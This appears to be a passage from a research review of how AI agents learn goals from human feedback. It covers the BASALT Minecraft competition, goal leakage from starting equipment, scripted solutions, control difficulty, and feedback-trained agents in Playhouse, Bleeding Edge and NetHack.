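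However, an agent that seeks novelty would have no reason to end the episode inside the cave, as the task requires, because that would cut its exploration short. Nothing in the plains indicates that digging down is against the rules, either. A preference for survival would help even less, because an agent that stays safe by standing still will not find a cave. Players can die in Minecraft, and one demonstrator fell into a ravine and died within five seconds.

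**Making a waterfall.** The equipment is a strong hint, because an agent that starts on a mountain with a bucket of water has few obvious uses for it. The agent doesn't even have to understand the hint. If it tries out whatever it is carrying, it will sooner or later pour the water, which will run downhill on a steep slope. BEDD says that the organisers chose the mountains to make the task easier.

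The bucket was not enough of a hint for the behavioural cloning agent of 2021, which typically made no waterfall. Naturally occurring waterfalls are also a distraction. According to AIcrowd's page, an agent without memory cannot easily tell whether the waterfall in front of it is one it made. An agent also cannot learn from its equipment what people find beautiful or where they would stand to take a picture.

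**Building a pen.** The fences, gates and food are a more specific hint of a pen than the bucket is of a waterfall. According to the 2021 task page, AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen*, the food is for luring animals. An experienced player would probably guess the task from the inventory, since players often pen animals to breed them for food. The inventory would help an agent without that knowledge much less. Such an agent might place some fences and happen to attract a cow while holding wheat, but it would rarely close a fence around two cows by chance.

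Even the experienced player could not guess all the conditions. The pen has to stand next to a house and hold only one kind of animal. Taking animals from the village's existing pens counts as harming the village, even though it might be the quickest way to get them.

The organisers gave away less with the equipment for the house-building task. They supplied materials for several types of village, so the inventory doesn't reveal which style they want, and the agent has to look at the existing houses to find out. The game sets the style of those houses to suit the landscape, whatever task the organisers choose. Matching that style is part of the goal only because the instructions ask for it, so the houses themselves reveal little about what the organisers want.

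The equipment for the pen is harder to classify. The test from the previous section is whether the environment would look different if people wanted something else. Here it would, since the organisers included fences in the inventory only because they wanted a pen. The inventory is therefore real evidence of what they intended, and a capable assistant should be able to use it. But the fences confound an experiment meant to measure what agents learn from demonstrations or comparisons, because agents can infer part of the goal from the fences instead.

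In all four tasks, the starting conditions reveal more about the main result than about the restrictions on it. The restrictions could therefore be a better test of learning from people, but only together with the main result, because an agent that does nothing never damages a village. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do poorly on all the detailed questions they put to judges, except the one about causing the least harm.

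### The missing baseline

An experiment could measure how much these hints help, but neither BEDD nor the retrospectives of the two competitions report one. Every agent on the 2021 leaderboard had information about the goal. The only agent without it on the 2022 leaderboard chose its actions at random.

The random agent came last on every task, but this is weak evidence against leakage. An agent that presses random keys 20 times a second will mostly undo its own movements, so its results don't show what wandering or systematic use of the equipment could achieve. Random play is also the zero point of the measure L from the previous section, so it cannot reveal a leak. The curious Atari agents and the Hopper agent with a constant reward were informative because they behaved competently without being given the goal.

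Milani and colleagues' 2022 scores rate each agent relative to the others on the same task. On FindCave, the random agent scored −1.80 and the behavioural cloning baseline −0.43, a difference of 1.37. The difference was 1.06 on the waterfall task, 0.95 on the pen and 0.74 on the house. This is a small clue that merely being able to walk around counts for more when the task is to find a cave. But the cloning agent had also learned from recordings of people finding caves, which could also explain the larger difference.

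Better baselines would be easy to design. One could be a script that walks forward, turns at obstacles and ends the episode at a random moment. Another could hold and use each item in turn, and a third could be a curious agent of the kind Burda and colleagues trained. Judges would compare videos of these baselines with videos of the other agents. If the baseline that uses each item made as many waterfalls as agents trained on demonstrations, the number of waterfalls would be poor evidence of learning from people.

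Researchers could also keep the starting conditions the same and change the goal, as Shin and colleagues did with CartPole. For example, they might give an agent the fences and food but train it to build a maze or lead a sheep out of the village. Or they could start all four tasks with the same large inventory, which would remove most of the hints from the equipment with little effort.

### Hand-written solutions

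People can also program the goal into an agent. Soon after the launch, a reader argued online that the competition would be more interesting if designers did not know the task in advance and the agent had to learn it entirely from demonstrations or a description. The reader could imagine solving the waterfall task without any machine learning, and worried that hand-written rewards and heuristics (rules of thumb) might succeed on tasks this simple but fail on harder ones.

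Rohin Shah replied that designers of real AI systems know the task in advance, and that the organisers did not want to ban strategies available in practice. Shah also saw the freedom as a test of a common claim in AI safety, that reward functions are hard to write. Anyone who believes this should be able to find tasks where people are free to write a reward function and still fail. Shah was less sure about heuristics, but predicted that they would not be enough either, unless designers put more work into them than it would take to build a system that learns from demonstrations.

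The results partly support this prediction. The winning entries in both years combined learned components with scripts. The 2021 winner's script threw the snowball when an image classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave, and the 2022 winner built its house with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. Both did better than entries that relied more on learning. But the 2022 winner scored 0.73 on average, while two human experts scored 2.17 and 2.43, so the scripts were far from solving the tasks.

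The organisers had tried to choose tasks that would resist such methods. Shah said in the same discussion that they had considered how hand-written rewards or heuristics might solve the candidate tasks and had dropped a couple as a result, though they could screen out only the solutions they thought of. Screening is sensible if the aim is to encourage research on learning from people, because a task that a short script can solve mainly rewards writing the script. But because the organisers had already removed tasks on which they expected scripts to succeed, failure on the remaining four is weak evidence of how often scripts would fail on fuzzy tasks in general.

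Shah's point about realism is good, but it weakens the conclusion BASALT was meant to support. If a programmer reads the task description and writes a rule that ends the episode in a cave, the agent's success reflects what a person told it, but does not show that the agent can learn a goal from feedback or that the same method would work for a different goal. To test that, the organisers could reveal the tasks only after teams had submitted their training code. Teams could still supply general knowledge about Minecraft, but not a script for building a particular pen.

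For research outside the competition, Shah relied partly on scientists' concern for their reputations, since it would be embarrassing to publish a paper that solved the tasks with special-purpose heuristics. BEDD's guidelines require unmodified environments, fixed test worlds and human judges, but do not restrict hand-written rules.

### Changing the old games instead

If the problem with Atari games is that they favour certain goals, researchers could change the games. A reader of Shah's newsletter suggested removing death from Pong and giving the agent a different goal, such as losing to an opponent that is also trying to lose. In Brick Breaker, a game like Breakout, the agent might have to break some bricks and leave others alone. Shah agreed that such changes could easily improve on the standard Atari and MuJoCo tests, but was not excited about them because the resulting tests would still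 seem unrealistic in an important way.

Later work has made this approach much easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers change values in the console's memory while a game runs. This takes so little time that agents can train on the variations about as fast as on the originals.

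In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from that paddle. In one variation, the opponent stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This ought to make the game no harder for a person, but it misleads an agent that has learned to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues tested ten types of agent on 17 games and about 30 variations, most of which made the games simpler. All ten did worse on average on the variations, although one, IMPALA, still scored above expert human level. They also tested 128 people, who adapted far better than the agents did. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes before playing the original and a variation.

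All these agents trained on the games' own rewards, so the study does not show how well agents learn from human feedback. Most of the variations also keep the original goal. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, one variation stops all the cars, but the chicken still has to cross. An agent that fails there may have learned the goal but lack the skill to pursue it in the changed game.

Some of the variations would still suit an experiment on leakage. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her. One variation removes the monkeys and their coconuts, which removes much of the punishment for playing badly. Researchers could train agents on human comparisons in both versions to see how much the feedback contributes without that punishment. In the altered Pong, they could train one agent to win and another to lose, and the number of points would measure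 both results without human judges.

This would be a cleaner experiment than BASALT for the narrow question of whether feedback taught an agent its goal. The environment stays the same while the goal changes, and the experiment takes few resources, so researchers can repeat it many times. But it works only for goals that a program can score, which again lets researchers tune their methods on the true reward. It also excludes goals such as building a beautiful waterfall or a house that suits its village, where people most need an alternative to writing a reward function.

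Crafter, a simplified world modelled on Minecraft, lies between the two. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* presents it as a way to make faster progress towards Minecraft, not as a replacement. The game generates a new world for every episode and automatically records which of 22 achievements an agent unlocks. Researchers can run it with or without a reward, and so measure how many achievements an agent unlocks without being given a goal.

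## Difficulty that has nothing to do with learning the goal

An agent can fail to build an animal pen because it does not know that people want one, or because it cannot close a line of fences and lead two cows inside. Better feedback helps with the first problem much more than the second. The judges see only the result, so they cannot tell from a missing pen which problem the agent had. The same features that make Minecraft's goals hard to guess also make its tasks long and its controls awkward. Most BASALT agents struggled long before the finer points of the instructions mattered.

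### How poor control hides a better method

If an agent must identify the goal and then carry it out, its success rate is the probability that it identifies the goal times the probability that it can then carry it out. Suppose method A identifies the goal 90 percent of the time and method B 50 percent. If agents can carry out a known goal only 5 percent of the time, A succeeds in 4.5 percent of episodes and B in 2.5 percent, so a 40-point difference in identifying the goal becomes a 2-point difference in success.

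It takes many episodes to tell such small percentages apart. A standard approximation for the number that each method needs is

n = 7.85 × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

where pA and pB are the two success rates. The constant 7.85 reflects two conventions, a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. In this example, n is about 1,320. If agents could carry out a known goal 80 percent of the time, about 34 episodes each would be enough.

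| Success at carrying out a known goal | Method A succeeds | Method B succeeds | Episodes needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | about 6,800 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | about 1,320 |
| 20% | 18% | 10% | about 290 |
| 80% | 72% | 40% | about 34 |
| 100% | 90% | 50% | about 17 |

The 2022 competition used ten test worlds per task. Its judges could prefer one agent over another for coming closer to success, even if both failed, so they needed fewer episodes than a count of successes would require. But an agent often comes closer because it walks and places blocks more competently, which may have little to do with learning the goal.

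Extra episodes do not help if the methods also differ in how well their agents carry out a known goal. Suppose A identifies the goal 90 percent of the time and B 50 percent, but A's agent carries out a known goal only 5 percent of the time and B's 10 percent. A then succeeds in 4.5 percent of episodes and B in 5 percent, so B scores higher despite being much worse at identifying goals. More episodes would make researchers more confident in the mistaken conclusion that B is better at identifying them.

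### Failing with the goal in plain sight

The clearest evidence that difficulty with control alone can make an agent fail comes from an experiment with an ordinary reward function. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents at OpenAI to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new Minecraft world. The agents earned a reward for each item on the way, beginning with logs, so they didn't need to learn the goal from people.

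An agent that started with a randomly initialised network earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. With the controls a human player uses, getting a log means attacking a tree for 60 steps in a row, or three seconds. Baker and colleagues estimated the chance that a random agent already facing a tree will do this at 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. An agent that never gets a log receives no reward for one. A person comparing clips of this agent would have the same problem, because no clip would show it getting a log.

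### What the 2021 agents learned

The BASALT results are harder to interpret. The 2021 cloning baseline walked to waterfalls but rarely made one. It may not have learned that the player has to create the waterfall, which would be a failure to learn the goal. Or it may have learned roughly when to pour water but given that rare action too low a probability to take it often. Its score is consistent with either explanation.

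The winning team, KAIROS, avoided the problem by programming most of the goal. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, say that behavioural cloning did not produce good policies from the 40 to 80 demonstrations supplied for each task. The team also tried GAIL, but found it infeasible with image observations and limited computing time. It ended up with four components:

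- An image classifier recognised 12 kinds of scene, such as a cave, a flat open space or animals inside a pen. People labelled 81,888 images to train it.
- A navigation policy copied how the demonstrators moved. The team removed every other kind of action from its training data.
- A position estimate added up the agent's own movements, at 0.216 metres per step of walking. It drifted whenever the agent got stuck behind an obstacle, because the software went on counting steps.
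- A state machine, a hand-written program that switches between subtasks, decided what to do next. In the pen task, it looked for open ground, ran a fixed building sequence, walked to where the agent had last seen animals and tried to lure them back.

This is a lot of human input, but little of it taught the agent its goal. The classifier learned from the labels what a cave looks like, while the instruction to stop inside one was written into the program.

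Goecks and colleagues also tested how much the learned navigation contributed. Seven people made 268 comparisons between videos of the full agent, a version that explored with random movements, a purely cloned agent and human players. TrueSkill, a system that turns such comparisons into ratings, gave the cloned agent 20.3, the random explorer 24.2, the full agent 25.5 and the humans 32.6. The full agent led the random explorer by only 1.3 points, and both ratings had an uncertainty of about 1.4. On the house task, the random explorer did better than the full agent. Most of the improvement over cloning therefore came from the classifier, the state machine and the scripts.

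Obsidian, the team in second place, came closer to the competition's purpose. Its method, IQ-Learn, learns a Q-function from demonstrations. A Q-function estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. The agent can use it as a policy by favouring actions with high values. The same function also implies a reward for each step:

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

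Here s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the value of being in it, and γ is the discount factor. IQ-Learn searches for a Q-function whose implied rewards favour what the demonstrators did. Obsidian's agent learned from the supplied demonstrations and its own practice, without extra labels. The team used essentially the same approach on all four tasks.

Even here, memory made a large difference, though it has nothing to do with learning the goal. Shah and colleagues report in their retrospective that the agent's network had a memory of earlier frames, which let it learn to swim, since swimming means repeating one action for many steps. Memory also helped the agent stay near a waterfall it had just made and end the episode there instead of wandering off, which often decided whether it succeeded. An agent that cannot remember pouring the water has trouble timing the picture, however well it has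 learned what the picture should show.

NotYourRL, which finished third, tried reward modelling, broadly following the method that Ibarz and colleagues had used in Atari. The team ran short of time and generated the preferences automatically instead of asking people. Its software ranked any human clip above any clip of the trained agent, any clip of the trained agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team's final entry was an agent trained only by imitation.

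The reward model's 80 percent accuracy is weak evidence that it had learned the goal and that the agent could not carry it out. A network could get many of those comparisons right by recognising smooth, human-looking camera movements, without learning what makes a good pen. The team suspected that the clips carried too little information about the task, and expected real human judgements to help. A better check would be to show the reward model pairs of human videos, one with a finished pen and one with a gap in the fence. If it scored the finished pen higher and the agent still built nothing, the problem would more likely be control.

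None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback, although the rules allowed up to ten hours of it during training. They relied instead on recordings, labelled images and programming.

### The same team with and without scripts

In 2022, the organisers gave every team VPT, a model that Baker and colleagues had trained to play Minecraft by imitating players in online videos. Teams could therefore start from an agent that already moved around competently. The leading methods still differed greatly in how much they learned from people.

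| Entry | Place | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | Played the tasks themselves | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | 1 | Image detectors, VPT for movement, scripts for building | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 2 | Copied actions from the most similar demonstration | 0.13 |
| voggite | 3 | Cloning with more weight on rare actions, plus hand-coded triggers | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | – | VPT fine-tuned on the demonstrations | −0.32 |
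| KAIROS | 9 | Demonstrations and live human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | 11 | Imitation, then reward modelling from comparisons | −0.38 |

The GoUp team noticed that all four tasks follow the same sequence, in which the agent walks around, finds a target and does something there. To train a detector, the team labelled about 10,000 images for caves and holes, 10,000 for flat ground, 4,000 for animals and 1,750 for mountain tops. According to the retrospective by Milani and colleagues, a script then checked the detector's results. When the detector found flat ground, the agent tried some movements there and the script compared the images before and after. The agent could also dig or place blocks to level the ground, and it moved on if that failed.

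*Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes UniTeam's agent, which copied actions from human demonstrations without training a policy. The agent used VPT to convert the last few seconds of play into a list of numbers, found the moment in the demonstrations with the most similar list, and copied what the human player did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (about six seconds). It stood still for the first second of each episode because it needed some recent images to search with.

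Voggite gave rare actions more weight in training to address the problem that had held back the 2021 cloning baseline. The team also wrote rules for what the agent should do after certain actions. For example, after pouring water, it should start climbing down the mountain to take a picture of the waterfall. Voggite scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, compared with −0.23 for the 2022 cloning baseline. This fits the idea that rare actions were part of the problem, but the hand-written rules could also explain the difference.

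KAIROS, which included several members of the 2021 team, took a different approach from the one that had won. It extended IQ-Learn with human comparisons of videos recorded during the agent's training, and the policy learned from both the demonstrations and a reward model attached to VPT. The organisers had hoped to see this kind of approach, and one of the competition's advisers chose it for a research prize, but it came ninth, just below the cloning baseline.

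The difference of 0.04 between KAIROS and the baseline is too small to mean much, and the entry may have had other faults. But the team won in its first year with scripts and a hand-written state machine, and came ninth in its second with live preferences and a better starting model. KABasalt, the other prize-winning team that tried to learn from comparisons, came eleventh after struggling to make VPT work with standard reinforcement learning software. These results suggest that a team with four days of computing time gains more from scripting the difficult actions than from improving its account of what people want. They are poor evidence that comparisons contain little information about the goal.

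Nobody came close to the two human experts, who had both worked on BEDD. GoUp's score of 0.73 was 1.44 below the weaker expert's. The gap between them was smallest on the waterfall task (1.21 against 1.94) and largest on the animal pen (0.28 against 2.46). A script can pour water from a bucket in much the same way every time, but animals move about and have to follow the player. Because the scores are relative, they do not measure how often anyone succeeded.

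The judges' more detailed answers do separate some of the skills, revealing problems that an overall score would hide. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues report that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the humans, but did badly on choosing a location and taking a good picture. The script had largely solved the physical part of that task, which made the agent's poor judgment of beauty easier to see. In the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at reaching places likely to have caves but struggled to find the caves themselves, probably because of its cave detector.

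### Who took part

The difficulty also affected who competed. MineRL Diamond, a sister competition with a known reward, attracted about 450 registrations and 1,190 submissions in 2021, against about 300 and 271 for BASALT. Only about five BASALT teams did something other than modify or extend the cloning code they had received. Shah and colleagues suspect four causes:

- The submission system was hard to use, partly because each team had to submit agents for four tasks.
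- Without a reward function, participants could not easily tell whether a change had improved their agent.
- The public leaderboard had too few human comparisons to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.
- Even finding a cave, the supposedly easy task, was difficult enough to make experiments slow.

Money was probably a smaller obstacle, since the organisers gave 500-dollar computing grants to 26 of the 27 participants who applied.

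An easier start brought in more teams in 2022. The number of teams rose from 37 to 63 and the number of submissions from 271 to 504, but the number of teams that got beyond the supplied baselines rose only from 10 to 11. Milani and colleagues infer that most of the growth came from less experienced teams.

### Giving agents the controls in advance

One remedy is to teach the agent to play before anyone tells it what to do. VPT does this with online videos, which are plentiful but do not record the players' key presses. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the result of the action is already visible. The network identified key presses with 90.6 percent accuracy. It then labelled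 about 70,000 hours of video, and a second network learned to play from the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT on videos of the early game, then trained it with the same diamond-pickaxe reward that the untrained agent had failed to learn from. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. The figures for human players with the same aim were 57, 15 and 12 percent. The reward specified the goal equally well for both agents, so the improvement came from what the fine-tuned agent had learned about playing during pretraining.

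Training the main VPT model took about nine days on 720 graphics processors, or 6,480 processor-days. BASALT's organisers allowed four days on a single, older processor when they retrained the finalists' agents for all four tasks. VPT's reinforcement learning stage took another 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, equivalent to more than 20 years of play. It also needed a penalty for departing too far from the pretrained model. Without it, while the agent was still learning to chop wood, it lost skills it would need later, and its progress stalled.

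OpenAI released the trained VPT models, so other researchers did not have to repeat the pretraining. But VPT's size makes it difficult to fine-tune, and a model trained on videos of people playing also picks up some of their usual goals. VPT did not remove the control problem from BASALT either. Every 2022 agent could move around the world, but according to Milani and colleagues, the agents differed mostly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

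*Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to UniTeam's entry, reports success rates for finding caves. Several methods used the same 100 cave demonstrations and were tested in 20 worlds that the researchers had checked for caves. The search method succeeded 40 percent of the time. Three sizes of VPT, fine-tuned by cloning, succeeded 15, 25 and 30 percent of the time, and GAIL never found a cave. Telling 40 percent from 30 percent takes about 350 episodes per method by the formula above. The researchers ran 600 for each, though repeated episodes in the same world are not fully independent. Running that many was feasible because an image classifier, not a person, decided whether the agent was in a cave.

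To make the test easier to run, however, they removed the agent's ability to end the episode and counted five seconds in a cave as success. In the original task, an agent has to recognise that it has found what people wanted and stop. In this version, an agent that wanders into a cave and keeps exploring can also pass. The change makes the experiment a better measure of whether an agent can get to a cave, but success is now weaker evidence that it has learned that caves are the goal.

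### A practice task with a reward

The 2022 competition added an introductory task called ObtainDiamondShovel, which BEDD also includes. The agent starts in a new world and earns a reward for each new stage on the way to making a diamond shovel, with 2,048 points for the shovel itself. A program can score the task immediately, so newcomers can check whether their software works and researchers can compare versions of an agent without paying judges. Shah and colleagues had already suggested in their proposal that participants use simpler Minecraft tasks with rewards to simulate human comparisons.

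The competition's scoring suited beginners better than researchers, as the organisers intended. It counted each agent's best episode out of 20, not its average. An agent that collects a diamond in 20 percent of episodes has a 99 percent chance of collecting one in at least one of 20 episodes, so an agent twice as reliable would score hardly any better at that stage.

A more basic limitation is that making a shovel requires different skills from the other tasks. An agent has to dig, craft and smelt in a fixed order, but it never has to match a village's style or choose a good view. If it trains directly on the reward, it also learns nothing from people. Hiding the reward and simulating feedback would recreate the hidden-reward test, and researchers would again be tempted to tune their methods on the true reward.

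Tree chopping is an easier test of this kind. *DIP-RL* (2023) infers preferences by comparing demonstrations with the agent's own behaviour, much as NotYourRL did, and trains a reward model on them. The agent matched human players on the largest number of logs collected in an episode. That measure favours an unsteady agent because it counts only the best episode, and *DIP-RL* lists more stable learning as future work. But the result shows that inferred preferences can support competent behaviour in Minecraft when the task is short and the logs are easy to count.

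### Small tests that isolate one skill

The opposite approach is to leave Minecraft and test one ability at a time. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built tiny environments for this purpose in *DERAIL*. They compare the environments to unit tests, which programmers use to check one part of a program before running the whole. Each task should be as simple as possible and test a single ability or fault, and together the tasks should cover a broad range of problems. Most are too small for control to be much of an obstacle, and sorting four numbers is among the harder ones.

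One pair of tasks tests for the bias that Kostrikov and colleagues found in Hopper. The agent can move back and forth between two positions or end the episode early. Each step earns 1 point in one version, so the agent should keep going, and loses 1 point in the other, so it should stop. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when steps earned points but did worse than random play when steps lost points. A third implementation had the opposite bias. A researcher who tested only one version could have mistaken either bias for successful learning.

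In the Branching task, the agent must make ten correct two-way choices in a row and gets no reward if it makes a mistake, so a random agent succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Methods that learn from demonstrations tend to do well because they can copy the correct path. The method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns from comparisons, often struggles because the agent may never produce a success for people to prefer. This may also have limited KAIROS in 2022, since comparing two failed pens gives little information about how to finish one.

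In InitShift, the expert starts at the top of a branching path and always turns right, towards the largest reward. The learner starts further down on the left, in a part the expert never visited, where the better choice is to turn left again. The demonstrations therefore contain no evidence about that choice, and several methods that learned from them did worse than random play. The comparison method succeeded easily because it could compare the learner's own attempts.

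Small environments also make fixes quick to test. Freire and colleagues suspected that their version of the comparison method explored too little, and tried three changes. Making the agent act at random 10 percent of the time gave scores similar to or better than the original's on every task. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour improved results on Branching but worsened them on two tasks with large spaces to explore. In Minecraft, a single overall score could easily have hidden both effects.

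These small tests are much less realistic than Minecraft. Freire and colleagues used optimal demonstrations and comparisons generated from the true reward, so their results don't show how people make mistakes or disagree. A method can also pass every test and still fail in Minecraft because of a problem that nobody thought to isolate. Small tests are most useful for explaining a failure or ruling out a known fault before an expensive trial in an open world.

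Later work has looked for a middle ground by grading the difficulty of larger tasks, so that researchers can see where an agent begins to fail, not only that it failed at the hardest version. *The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn by imitation, has 50 simulated tasks with four difficulty levels each. Its main comparison between models uses only ten of the tasks, so the researchers also trained two models on all 50 to check that those ten were representative.

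BASALT could use a similar check on control. Before training an agent on human feedback, researchers could give it the goal directly, for instance with a hand-written program that controls when it looks for flat ground, builds and stops. Its success rate would estimate e, the chance of carrying out a known goal. If this agent built a pen in 5 percent of episodes and the one trained on feedback did so in 4.5 percent, the feedback would have conveyed the goal about 90 percent of the time. A reliable estimate would take well over a thousand episodes, so a low success rate at this stage would mainly be a reason to improve the agent's control before comparing ways of teaching it goals.

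## Rich worlds where human feedback did improve agents

Learning from comparisons did little for the BASALT agents trained this way, but feedback has helped in other rich worlds. It improved agents in a simulated house. It also improved agents in a console game and in the dungeon game NetHack, where the feedback came from a program or a language model instead of people. Most of these agents could already do the task some of the time, and the feedback made them succeed more often or choose one outcome over another.

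### Five million marks in a simulated house

Playhouse is a simulated house that DeepMind built for research on agents that interact with people. One player, the setter, asks questions or gives instructions, such as to put a roll of tissue in the bathtub. Another player, the solver, answers the questions or carries out the instructions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) first trained a solver by behavioural cloning on recordings of two people playing together. People then played as setters with this agent, and raters watched recordings of these sessions and marked moments of progress or error. If the setter asks for an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, raters should mark picking up the duck as progress and wandering into the wrong room as an error.

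The raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 14 per episode. The recordings add up to roughly 30,000 hours.

The researchers chose marks because whole episodes were hard to compare. Setters could ask for anything, so two episodes rarely involved the same task. The reward model therefore applies the comparison formula to two moments in one episode. If only positive marks lie between them, it learns to give the later moment a higher value U, and if only negative marks do, a lower one. The reward for each step is the change in value:

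r = U(next moment) − U(current moment)

Adding 100 to every value of U leaves these rewards unchanged, so the arbitrary overall level of a reward model, which can make survival a goal on Hopper, cancels out.

For about a third of the training episodes, the researchers also created a false example by swapping in an instruction or a reply from another episode. This trained the reward model to score behaviour against the instruction, since picking up a duck is progress only if someone has asked for it.

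The agent needed far more practice than live setters could supply, so the software recreated the start of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. Because a recorded setter cannot answer questions, the agent could not learn to ask for clarification this way.

The comparison agent had the same network but learned by cloning and a related self-supervised method, without the marks. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, its success rate stopped rising after about 700,000 updates. Further training that included the learned reward roughly doubled the rate. In live sessions, people judged the agent trained on feedback successful 89 percent of the time, which was higher than the cloned agent's rate and about 93 percent of the rate for human solvers. The feedback-trained agent also beat a cloned agent with more than twice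 as many parameters on 162 scenarios from episodes where people had tried to challenge the agent.

Some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice rather than the marks. Agents that practised six scripted tasks with programmed rewards did well on those tasks but badly on the 162 scenarios, which suggests that practice isn't the whole explanation, although their practice was much narrower. A cleaner control would replay the same episodes with the marks shuffled, so that the agent got equal practice but no useful feedback.

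Goal leakage is unlikely to explain the improvement, because thousands of instructions could apply to the same house. But both agents received the instruction and had seen people carry out similar ones, so the marks may have taught the agent what people meant, or only made it better at doing what it already understood. The gains were larger on tasks involving movement than on questions, which fits the second possibility but does not rule out the first.

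Abramson and colleagues also repeated the process on one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent and another 66,000 with its improved successor. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round scored higher than people did.

### One agent, different goals

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one agent towards different goals, as Shin and colleagues did with CartPole. They used Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox. Players start at one of four points on a small island and run for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, which launch them towards the main battlefield.

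The agent saw the game's screen and acted through gamepad controls. After training to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play, it reached a pad in 56 percent of 1,000 test episodes, while an agent acting at random never did. Further training to imitate 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89 percent and spread the agent's choices more evenly among the pads.

The researchers then picked one pad as the goal. A short rule ranked attempts that reached it highest, followed by attempts that reached another pad, then attempts that reached none. Within each group, faster attempts ranked higher. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, and the agent practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play. It learned to go to the left pad consistently. With an additional training step, another copy learned to go to the right pad just as reliably.

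The two copies had the same game, starting network and demonstrations, so leakage cannot explain why one went left and the other right.

Without the additional step, the agent trained to go right succeeded only about 40 percent of the time after a day, because it had rarely reached the right pad from the starting points on the right. The reward model therefore had few successful attempts from there to reinforce. Before this training, only 1 percent of the agent's successful trips to the right pad had begun at those points. Half of all episodes began there, so an agent that knew the route only from the left could succeed at most 50 percent of the time. If the agent had reached the right pad in about 30 percent of episodes overall, its success rate from the right-hand points was only about 0.6 percent.

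The additional step addressed this by training the agent, before reinforcement learning began, to imitate the 20 percent of its own recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest.

### A language model as the judge

NetHack is a turn-based game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. About 10 to 20 percent of its screens include a short message, such as a report that a door has opened. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used these messages to get feedback without human judges. They gave Meta's language model Llama 2 500,000 pairs of messages and asked which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. They trained a reward model on the answers, then used its rewards to train an agent from scratch to play the game.

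The reward for a message shrank each time it recurred in an episode. Without this rule, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons although it had no action for doing so.

The agent finished with a higher game score than an agent trained directly on the score. Curiosity alone could have explained this, since curious agents can score well in games that reward exploration, so the researchers also tested three methods that reward novelty and a version of their own method that gave every message the same value. None was competitive, which shows that Llama 2's choices contributed.

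Those choices reflected a goal even when the researchers did not supply one. The usual prompt mentioned gold, killing monsters and going down the stairs. When the researchers removed these hints, the agent did worse but still performed strongly, because Llama 2 had already learned how people usually play NetHack. Since the usual goal came from Llama 2 rather than from the game, a good score is weak evidence that the method can convey an unusual goal.

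Changing the prompt tested this more directly. Compared with a prompt without hints, asking for gold produced 106 percent more gold, and asking for combat produced 150 percent more kills. Asking the agent to descend the dungeon increased descents by only 17 percent, perhaps because Llama 2 already treated descending as part of the game. As in Bleeding Edge, only the feedback differed between the agents.

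The agent's treatment of its pet is further evidence. NetHack players have a pet, and killing it raises the score. An agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for an agent trained on Llama 2's preferences. The second figure varied widely between runs, but the agent could hardly have learned from the score to spare its pet.

Other researchers have replaced human judges with models that can interpret images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses such a model to compare pairs of clips, so the game does not need to describe its own events in words.

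### What simulated comparisons leave out

The judgments in Bleeding Edge came from a one-line rule rather than from people, which is common practice. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on learning from human preferences in robotics takes its comparisons from a known reward function because people cost too much.

Jelley and colleagues compared all the pairs among 1,000 recorded attempts, about 500,000 comparisons. They estimate that a person would need less than an hour to make 100 comparisons, so the savings could be up to 5,000 hours of human work. The team could also test how the number of comparisons affected the results.

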